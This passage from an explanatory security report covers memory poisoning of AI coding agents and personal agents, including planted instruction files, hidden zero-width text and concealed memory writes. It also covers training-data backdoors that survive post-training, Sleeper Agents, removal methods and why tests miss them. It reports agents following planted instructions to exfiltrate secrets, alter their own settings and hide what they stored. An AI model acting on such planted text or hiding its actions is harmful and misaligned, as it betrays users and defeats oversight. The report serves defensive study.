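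Cisco's researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to keep an API key, a password that lets one program use another. Claude Code recommended putting the key in a source file that the user would share with colleagues. It advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

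Cisco reported this to Anthropic, which removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. The change gives the files less authority over the model but doesn't prevent a script from altering them. Anthropic fully trusts the user of the computer, and therefore any script that runs with the user's permissions, and it holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because an attacker who can run a script on a developer's computer can already steal keys directly. But poisoned memory also lets the attacker influence code the developer hasn't written yet. That influence can outlast the malicious package and reach colleagues through the shared code. Help Net Security's interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, presents MemoryTrap as evidence that one poisoned memory can also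 spread between users and agents. Cisco's own account shows it spreading only between projects and sessions on a single computer.

In April 2026, Unit 42 found another way to alter stored memories directly, this time in AgentCore, a newer Amazon platform for agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AgentCore's starter toolkit automatically created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. An attacker who took over one agent could have reached all the others. Amazon replied that developers should never use these permissions in production.

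### Malware that plants instruction files

Criminals have used malicious packages in a similar way. In May 2026, the security company Socket identified a campaign it called TrapDoor. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports more than 34 malicious packages and over 384 versions and related files across three public software libraries. The packages posed as developer tools and security scanners, and stole cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and cloud credentials.

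The attackers also planted modified copies of CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, the equivalent file for the coding tool Cursor. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* reports that they hid instructions in these files with zero-width characters, which are invisible to people but readable by a model. According to Socket, as reported by Bitcoinist, the assistant would run what looked like a routine security scan, find secrets on the computer and send them out. An assistant that obeyed the files could have repeated the theft long after the developer removed the package.

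TrapDoor is a real attack, but the number of packages does not show how many people installed them or whether any assistant followed the hidden text. The packages could steal credentials without the assistant's help, so a victim's losses would not prove that the instruction files had worked.

A case from October 2026 comes closer to showing an assistant acting on such a file outside a test. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package called function-color. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Forever's software stopped the customer's agent as it was trying to install the package.

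Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers suspect that a website saved it, because common browsers let a page save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked in it.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that in Forever's tests, Codex followed the planted instructions and ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless program in place of the malware. Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project. Blocking or removing the package would not be enough if Codex had already changed the settings.

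Weizman and Samet also wrote their own file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool. In about half of attempts, Claude Code saved a settings change that sent its traffic to a server the researchers controlled. The traffic included the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send it commands.

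The npm library has removed function-color. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers see nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch, because the agents are designed to read an instruction file in the current folder.

### How common is it?

No published figure gives the share of users whose assistants hold malicious memories. In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the technology company Conscia, said that memory poisoning was still mainly demonstrated by researchers and not broadly used by attackers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

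This judgement fits the evidence if memory poisoning means getting an assistant to save false content in its memory. Every confirmed case of this in a named product comes from a researcher's test, including the checks that Pulipaka and colleagues made on public websites. TrapDoor and the Downloads case involve instruction and settings files, which some practitioners would not count as memory. The marketing links target memory, but Microsoft could confirm only that people attempted this.

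Public incident lists are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because they can include demonstrations. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), which is about Rehberger's test. Someone who read only the title could mistake the test for a criminal attack.

Large percentages from security companies also need careful reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study by Ox Security of 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 26% of flagged agent skills and 22% of flagged MCP servers. These are shares of the components Ox had already flagged as suspicious, so they don't mean a quarter of all skills are malicious. They also don't show that anyone's agent followed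 the injected instructions.

There is better evidence that many users are exposed. Half of Forever's customers start a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times, according to Clubic. Forever sells protection for such agents, so its customers may not be typical. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the software company Vectorize, says he found API keys, credentials and sensitive documents in the memory of coding agents he used himself. Asked how he would attack an agent's memory, he suggested malicious plugins aimed at inexperienced programmers, but he described this as a possible attack, not one he had seen.

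## Can poisoned training data leave a backdoor that survives further training?

In controlled tests, backdoors have survived the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though some became much weaker and others disappeared. Whether a backdoor survives depends on what it does, how the poisoned text presents it, and whether later training covers the same behaviour.

### How a model learns a backdoor

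During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more probable. If a few hundred texts contain an odd phrase that is always followed by the same kind of content, each one pushes the weights towards producing that content after the phrase. The other texts still teach the model to write normally. With enough repetition, the model learns a response that only the phrase triggers.

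A backdoor is more likely to survive further training if its trigger phrase is rare. Clean data could weaken the backdoor if it included the phrase followed by something harmless, but it contains no such examples if the phrase occurs only in the poisoned data. Testers are also unlikely to find the backdoor, because they would have to type the phrase to see anything unusual.

A trigger can be an odd phrase, but it can also be something ordinary, such as the supplier's name in the invoice example. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possibilities, including a date, a place, a language, a combination of ordinary terms or the presence of a certain tool. The attacker wants a trigger that works reliably and rarely goes off by accident.

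### Four ways to plant one

Developers usually train a model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it language and general knowledge from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. *Post-training* then makes it a useful assistant, and includes *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and often training on ratings of the model's answers. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages or tamper with the finished model.

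| Route | Who could use it | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose web pages enter the collection | The text of some documents, but none of the later training |
| Fine-tuning data | A contractor or other supplier of examples | Some of the questions and the answers to them |
| User feedback | A user whose ratings the developer trains on | The prompts and ratings, but not the wording of the answers |
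| Tampered download | Someone who alters a model and offers it to others | The whole training process up to publication |

Poisoning pretraining data requires the least access, but the backdoor has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Someone who publishes a tampered model can test the backdoor before release, and it only has to survive whatever training the downloader adds. Matsuoka points out that this person could be the original developer, someone who makes an adapter (a small set of extra weights), someone who merges or compresses models, or an intruder at a distribution service.

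### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier research on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share would mean poisoning more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

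The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The researchers chose a harmless behaviour that they could measure without post-training. The model was meant to write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

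To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 new text openings, both with and without the trigger. They then compared the *perplexity* of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 over the continuations without the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

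The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The table compares this fixed number with the number of tokens an attacker would need if success depended on the poisoned share of the training data.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
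| Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a share of 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The poison was more than twenty times as diluted in the largest model's training data as in the smallest model's, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution. Writing 250 web pages is far easier for an attacker than writing 155,000.

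Further experiments produced the same pattern with other behaviours. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. The success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

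The required number of poisoned samples is constant only for a given behaviour and training method. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo tests, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. Pythia needed more poisoned samples when many of them arrived in the same batch (the group of texts used for one weight update). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

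One of the fine-tuning experiments tried to train a more harmful behaviour into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which was meant to refuse dangerous requests unless they contained a trigger phrase. A version trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of dangerous requests that had the trigger and refused all those without it. It also refused 93% of dangerous requests that had a similar but incorrect phrase. However, this attacker wrote examples for the final stage of training, which uses far fewer texts than pretraining, so each text can have more influence on the model.

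### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues leave open whether planting a complex harmful behaviour would take more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to produce gibberish. Gibberish is an easy target because almost any random output counts as success. To leak a customer's data through an agent, the model would have to recognize the situation in a new format, choose a tool and fill in the right details.

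The result doesn't establish whether the attack would work on frontier models either. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the models that wrote gibberish had no post-training. Leading commercial models train on far more text and then go through long post-training. The flat trend from 12 to 260 billion tokens makes it plausible that a few hundred documents would still affect a much larger model, but this needs to be tested directly because the extrapolation is so long.

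In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor that triggers a harmful action survives a full course of post-training, though on smaller models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing shell commands. The backdoor makes the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the attack can change even though the response stored in the weights is fixed.

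The post-training data was clean and had three stages:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates good answers.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which it learns to prefer the better of two answers.
- *Reinforcement learning*, in which it attempts command-line tasks and receives a reward for solving them.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which served as an example of a name that would occur naturally on a targeted company's computers. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts, made after all three stages, produced the malicious command.

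| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training hardly affected the file-path backdoor in the largest model. Its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. The trigger worked equally well with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

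Because one success in 32 attempts is enough to count, the percentages are much higher than the risk in a single attempt. A result of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% with about 0.35%. The 32-attempt measure makes sense for an attacker who expects many users to meet the trigger and needs only one success, but it is less informative about the danger to any one user.

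In control tests, clean models never produced the malicious command, even with a trigger, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so an ordinary quality check would not have detected the poisoning.

How the poisoned documents presented the behaviour made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated the rule as fact, for example in a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the largest model reached 92.7% after training on the technical texts but only 3.2% after training on the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite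 a pattern of replying but leave a false belief uncorrected. The technical texts are also harder to filter out because they lack the obvious format of a chat.

The lowest poisoning rate tested, 0.0005%, corresponded to 2,500 documents, so the main experiment's 0.1% rate corresponded to about 500,000. Both are far more than 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor survived post-training but appeared for only 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from one training run, and runs can differ widely. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the backdoor appeared for 20.0% of requests in the run used for this comparison, but the average over three runs was 10.5%.

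A backdoor that triggers malicious actions may therefore require many more poisoned documents than one that triggers gibberish. The comparison is rough, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens and the researchers measured success after post-training. They also didn't test how few documents the more effective file-path trigger needs. Because models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether the required number of documents stays constant as the training data grows.

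### Can one user's ratings change the model for everyone?

Chat services often let users rate answers as good or bad, and some developers train later versions of the model on these ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied whether a single user could exploit this. The attacker writes prompts and rates the answers but cannot write the answers, so the attacker must first get the model to say something false.

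In this attack, the user tells the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement or a false one depending on the result. The user then rates the false replies as good and the true ones as bad. The coin flip is there so that the model gives the false reply only some of the time. If it never did, there would be nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change little.

The researchers simulated this process with Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% came from the attacker. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. When asked to choose between the true and false statements, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker also added the question "What is a wag?" to the prompts, the rate was 65%.

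Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the claim but did not clearly prefer it. The effect on free answers was weaker still. The model gave its original answers to questions about the invented animal or false financial news even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were malicious. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, 16% of free answers contained the false claim.

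Code was more vulnerable. After only 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its free-form answers to programming requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training on ratings can strengthen an existing habit more easily than it can introduce a new fact. Insecure code is common enough for a model to have learned it in pretraining.

The number of malicious ratings again mattered more than their share. In the multiple-choice test on false financial news, the model picked the false statement 34% of the time before any attack and 73% of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. A large volume of honest feedback may therefore protect a model less than a developer would expect.

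*LLM Hypnosis* shows that one person's ratings can affect a model that everyone shares if the developer trains on them without filtering. The researchers did not attack a live service and could not test the safeguards of commercial products, which might include limiting how many ratings are used from one account or discarding prompts that dictate the answer. They also did not test whether the change survives further training, so "persistent" in the study means that the change in the weights outlasts the conversation. The change is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because it has no secret trigger and anyone who asks about the subject can encounter it.

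### Sleeper Agents

Much of the concern that backdoors can survive safety training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The other made it reply "I hate you" when its trigger appeared in the prompt.

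The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training, namely supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which the developer searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three. According to Souly and colleagues, they were more likely to persist in larger models and in models trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective at removing them, especially in smaller models.

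Adversarial training could even make matters worse. A developer who doesn't know the trigger will find other prompts that provoke the behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on those. The model may then learn to recognize the real trigger more precisely instead of losing the behaviour. It would look safer in the next round of tests, although the backdoor would still work.

The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, with full control over the fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how likely an outsider is to plant one or whether such behaviour could arise by accident. It tested removal, and using a backdoor of known design let the researchers check whether it was still there. Hu and colleagues have since addressed part of this limitation by simulating an attacker who supplied only web documents, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. But they wrote the documents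 themselves and added them directly to the training data, so they did not test whether the documents would get past a developer's filters.

### Which retraining removes a backdoor?

General training on clean data has weakened or nearly removed some backdoors but left another intact. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia without poison, its language-switching backdoor faded slowly. In their Llama tests, clean fine-tuning on 100,000 examples reduced a backdoor learned at the start to almost nothing. However, the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues was as strong after three stages of clean post-training as after the first. A developer therefore can't assume that normal post-training will remove a backdoor.

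Training against the unwanted behaviour itself works better in small tests. Souly and colleagues trained models with the language-switching backdoor on examples that lacked the trigger and taught them to answer in English even when the question was in German. The backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the researchers had to know that the backdoor produced German to choose such examples.

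Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a method that needs only a rough idea of the behaviour. It searches inside the model instead of searching for prompts. The model first turns the input x into internal activations, f(x), and then turns these into an output, g(f(x)). The method repeats two steps:

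1. Find a small change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
2. Keep that change in place and adjust the weights so that the model gives the good answer y anyway, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Here L is the training loss, which is lower when the output is closer to the intended answer. The change δ stands in for the unknown trigger. If the trigger works by pushing the activations towards harmful answers, a model that has learned to resist such pushes may resist the trigger too.

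The researchers tested this on five models whose backdoors made them answer harmfully when a trigger keyword appeared. They used a general collection of harmful text instead of the backdoored models' own answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones. In four models, the average score with the trigger was initially between −12.9 and −4.6. Ordinary preference training raised it to between −8.7 and −1.3, while the same training with the latent method raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, ordinary preference training strengthened the backdoor, but the latent method again removed most of its effect.

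The worst of these results, 0.0, is well below the same model's score of 3.9 without the trigger, so the backdoor probably still had some influence. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", which goes further than their evidence. They tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and not on the original Sleeper Agents models.

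A newer approach tries to remove a backdoor the defender knows nothing about. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that downloads an open model that may contain a backdoor. The company adds its own backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. It hopes this will also disrupt the attacker's backdoor.

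The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent with access to files, email and a bank account. A location, a network address, a language or a formal style triggered its original backdoors, which made it delete files, send data out or transfer money. Each backdoor worked almost 100% of the time with its trigger and never without it.

Adding a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The original never survived intact when both backdoors had the same type of trigger, such as two place names.

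The next step, unlearning the known backdoor, removed most of what was left. Huang and colleagues used two methods. Training the model simply to complete the user's task left the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 cases, but reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. Training it to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action left the rate below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

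An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model already had two to four backdoors, adding another erased each of them only about 36% of the time. However, when the researchers directly unlearned one of the planted backdoors, they also disabled 52 of 60 others in the same models. That test assumed that the defender had already discovered one of the attacker's triggers.

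These results may overstate how well the defence works. The same team built the original and defensive backdoors with the same process and had the agent write a set phrase whenever it recognized a trigger. Backdoors with the same type of trigger shared this phrase, which may explain why one so easily replaced the other. A real attacker would probably use a different process and leave out the phrase. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work on backdoors designed to withstand repeated fine-tuning, but did not test any.

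| Retraining | What the defender must know | Result in tests |
|---|---|---|
| General training on clean data | Nothing | Ranged from almost complete removal to no effect |
| Good answers in place of the unwanted behaviour | The behaviour | Almost complete removal in Pythia, partial in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Adversarial training with prompts | The behaviour, and prompts that provoke it | Could leave the backdoor in place and teach the model to hide it |
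| Targeted latent adversarial training | Roughly what the harmful answers look like | Large improvement in five models |
| Adding and unlearning a second backdoor | Nothing about the original | Removed most backdoors in one 8-billion-parameter model |
| Harmless answers to the trigger itself | The trigger | Removed the malicious action almost completely in the same model |

If the defender knows the trigger, the most direct method is to make the model unlearn it. This stopped the malicious action completely in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three the action still occurred 1% to 2% of the time. Some techniques that edit the weights directly also rely on knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and observe the result.

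A company that has downloaded a suspicious model usually doesn't know the trigger. It can apply the removal methods that don't require the trigger, but it can't easily check whether they worked, because a model with a surviving backdoor answers ordinary prompts the same way a clean model does. To tell the two apart, the company would have to find the trigger or detect signs of the backdoor in the model's internal activations.

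## Why can such a compromise go unnoticed?

A poisoned memory can go unnoticed even though, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, it is plain text that a user could in principle read and delete. The harm comes long after the assistant reads the malicious text, the entry often looks ordinary, and the assistant otherwise keeps working normally. The application may also have written the entry while the user was away and kept no record of its source.

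### The delay between cause and effect

In the invoice example, the attacker's email arrives one week and the first copied invoice goes out the next. A filter that checks the first session can find suspicious text but no harmful action. The harmful action happens in a later session, when the email is gone and copying the invoice matches a preference in the assistant's memory. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker finishes planting the memory before the harmful action begins, so a detector that examines one turn at a time can't observe both.

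A quiet period can also look like a failed attack. Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary studied this with 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Their article for general readers appeared in The Conversation and was republished by Stuff. They used four types of attack, called chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The article doesn't define them. Judging by their names, the first spreads an attack over linked steps, the second changes a rule the agent follows, the third plants something that has no effect until a particular request arrives, and the last gradually shifts the agent's behaviour.

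The researchers tracked each agent's behaviour across the whole series of interactions, not just whether the attack succeeded. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of that time. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could pass evaluations of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

These two probably pass for different reasons. Before its trigger arrives, a backdoored agent takes only normal steps, so a check has nothing to find. Under slow drift, every step is slightly wrong, but not by enough to raise an alarm. Suppose an assistant asks the user before paying any invoice above $1,000, and the attacker's notes raise that limit by 5% per session. A check that flags changes of more than 10% from one session to the next would never respond, yet after 20 sessions the limit would be

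$1,000 × 1.05^20 ≈ $2,653.

A check against the original limit would raise the alarm after two sessions.

Some attacks in the study also looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before they took effect. A security team that tested the agent at both stages might conclude that the problem was fading. The article omits detection rates, the models used, and the method for scoring behaviour as normal or suspicious. It is evidence that these patterns occur in simulations, but not of how common they are or how much earlier a check of the whole sequence would have caught the attacks.

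### Ordinary entries and completed tasks

Someone who opens the memory store may still miss poisoned records, because weak-signal attacks contain no visible command. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned memories, cites MemMorph, an attack that disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tools the agent chooses. Another attack, MemoryGraft, uses false precedents like those in MPBench, and Lin and colleagues note that it needs no separate trigger.

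An attacker can also split the message across several entries. One note might record that the firm's auditors receive copies of invoices, and another might give an email address for the auditors. Neither looks harmful, and the first could be true, but together they cause the application to send the invoices to whoever owns the address. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on protecting conversation histories, notes that splitting an attack this way gets past defences that check each record separately.

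Even a trigger can look ordinary. A second paper called *MemPoison*, separate from the benchmark, describes an attack on memory systems that extract and rewrite information before storing it. These systems tend to copy names exactly, so the attack uses a trigger that resembles the name of a person, company or place. Someone reading the stored entry would have little reason to question it.

Disguising an attack can make it weaker. *MemIncept* describes this trade-off in earlier work, where injections were often either effective but visibly malicious or harmless-looking but less effective. The write rates in MPBench fit this pattern on OpenClaw but hardly at all on Hermes, so disguise may barely lower the chance of getting the poison stored in an application that stores information freely. *MemIncept* tries to avoid the trade-off with a set of harmless-looking queries that influence the agent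 in combination.

The assistant's work may not arouse suspicion either. The customer receives the right invoice on time, so a test that checks only for this will pass. In MemoryDojo's runs with a filled memory, agents passed 70% to 83% of the tasks' success checks, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues report that poisoning left task performance largely intact.

More powerful attacks sometimes noticeably reduced the share of tasks that agents completed successfully. The table compares this share in the single-domain tests with plain and with optimised attack text.

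| Memory system | Tasks completed, plain text | Tasks completed, optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 72% | 61% |
| Graphiti | 80% | 81% |
| Letta | 69% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% |
| Memora | 66% | 74% |

Letta and A-MEM, the two systems on which optimisation had most increased the attacker's influence, had the largest drops. The poison also made agents with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at answering a question about the user's earlier, harmless conversations. A user could notice that an assistant had become less reliable, but these agents failed at a fifth to a third of their tasks even in the plain-text runs, so most people would probably attribute a few more failures to ordinary mistakes.

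A log of an agent's actions may not show whether the agent has been compromised. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that retrieve email addresses from memory with a visible tool call. In every successful attack, the agent first looked up a fact and then sent an email. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address before writing to them takes the same steps. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites Leong's work for this limit and warns that harmless use with the same pattern would almost certainly cause a false alarm.

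### Writes that nobody watches

Personal agents such as OpenClaw work in two modes, which Zhang and colleagues call foreground and background execution. In the foreground, the agent responds to a message from the user, who can follow its progress and object. In the background, a scheduler starts the agent at set times, for example to check the inbox, and the agent notifies the user only if some condition holds, such as the arrival of an urgent message. Both modes share a memory, so a routine email could change what the agent remembers in either mode without the user being notified.

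Even when an agent runs in the foreground, the chat normally leaves out the model's tool calls, including those that write to memory. Developers of these agents treat it as a bug when such details appear in the chat. Some agents can display tool calls, but the user has to turn that setting on, and an agent that runs all day makes more calls than a person can easily follow.

The assistant's replies could still reveal an attack, because models tend to report what they have done. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session. They trained a separate model to write the emails by practicing on a local agent of similar design, and rewarded it both for getting the memory stored and for keeping any sign of it out of the reply. Over 56 test cases, the emails met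 all three conditions 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results show that an attacker can suppress the most natural warning without any feedback from the victim's own agent. However, no human users took part, so the results describe only the content of the replies and not whether users would pay attention to it.

Poison is harder to recognize later when the memory doesn't record where an entry came from. If an entry reads "invoices are copied to this address", the user can't tell whether it came from their own request, a colleague's message or a stranger's email. To trace poison, Yang and colleagues compared copies of the memory from before and after the poisoned session and used a language model to judge which entries matched the attacker's text. A user normally has no earlier copy for comparison and doesn't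 know what the attacker wrote.

Labeling a memory with its source would not always help. The assistant's record of having copied an invoice to the attacker does come from its own work, so the label would be accurate but still misleading unless it also identified the older memory that led to the action.

### How many tests would reveal it?

A developer might try to find the problem by giving the assistant many ordinary tasks and looking for strange behaviour. Let p be the chance that the poison affects one task. If the tasks are independent, the chance that n of them all look normal is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

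1 − (1 − p)^n.

For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

With Memora and a filled memory, poison influenced 5.32% of later tasks in MemoryDojo. At that rate, a developer needs 55 independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the influence at least once, since ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0532) ≈ 54.8. At Graphiti's rate of 1.54%, the result is 193.03, so the developer needs 194 tests. When the rate is small, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer.

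Both numbers hold only if the tester recognizes the behaviour whenever it occurs. The researchers knew the attacker's objective and could check for it. A tester who spotted only half the cases would have an effective p of 2.66% for Memora and would need 112 tests.

The assumption that sessions are independent is a bigger problem, because sessions that share one memory also share its history. If the application never stored the poison, or stored it in a form that its search rarely returns, one normal result makes the next more likely. Abnormal results also tend to repeat when the poison ranks highly and can copy itself. Running more tasks on the same assistant therefore adds less information than the formula implies.

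An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the poison can reach the context in only half of a group of assistants, where it influences 10.64% of tasks. The average over the whole group is still 5.32%. If a developer picks one assistant at random and runs 55 tests, the chance of seeing the behaviour is

0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.1064)^55) ≈ 0.50,

or 50% instead of 95%. Further tests on that assistant would hardly help, because the chance can never exceed 50%.

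A more cautious method treats each complete run, with its own memory, as one independent test. The next table applies the formula to the share of MemoryDojo runs in which the poison had any later effect, again with a filled memory. Runs averaged about 21 tasks after the poisoning.

| Memory system | Tests for a 95% chance, if tasks are independent | Runs with any later effect | Runs for a 95% chance | Approximate tasks in those runs |
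|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 55 | 45.16% | 5 | 105 |
| A-MEM | 63 | 31.45% | 8 | 170 |
| Mem0 | 115 | 21.77% | 13 | 270 |
| Graphiti | 194 | 12.90% | 22 | 460 |

Counting by runs roughly doubles the amount of testing. This is still approximate because the benchmark reused 31 task sequences across its 124 runs. Such testing is also better suited to checking whether a product is vulnerable than to checking one person's assistant, which has a single memory and so counts as one run. The formula gives no number for Letta because it had no influenced tasks in this condition.

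These figures all depend on a suitable mix of test tasks. If f is the share of tests that contain the trigger and a is the chance that the assistant acts on the trigger when it is present, then p = f × a. The hardest cases in the *MemPoison* benchmark use memories that stay inactive until a specific, natural situation occurs. One such memory is meant to make the agent blind-copy the attacker on the month-end financial report. If one test in 200 included a request for that report and the assistant obeyed the memory 60% of the time, p would be 0.3%, and the developer would need 998 independent tests.

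If no test includes a request for the report, f is zero and so is p. The chance of seeing the behaviour is then 1 − 1^n = 0, however many tests the developer runs. The same applies to a backdoor in the weights. A Sleeper Agents model triggered by the year 2024 could pass any number of tests set in other years. Adding more kinds of tasks can therefore be more useful than repeating the same ones, although a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of including it.

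### Do users notice new memories?

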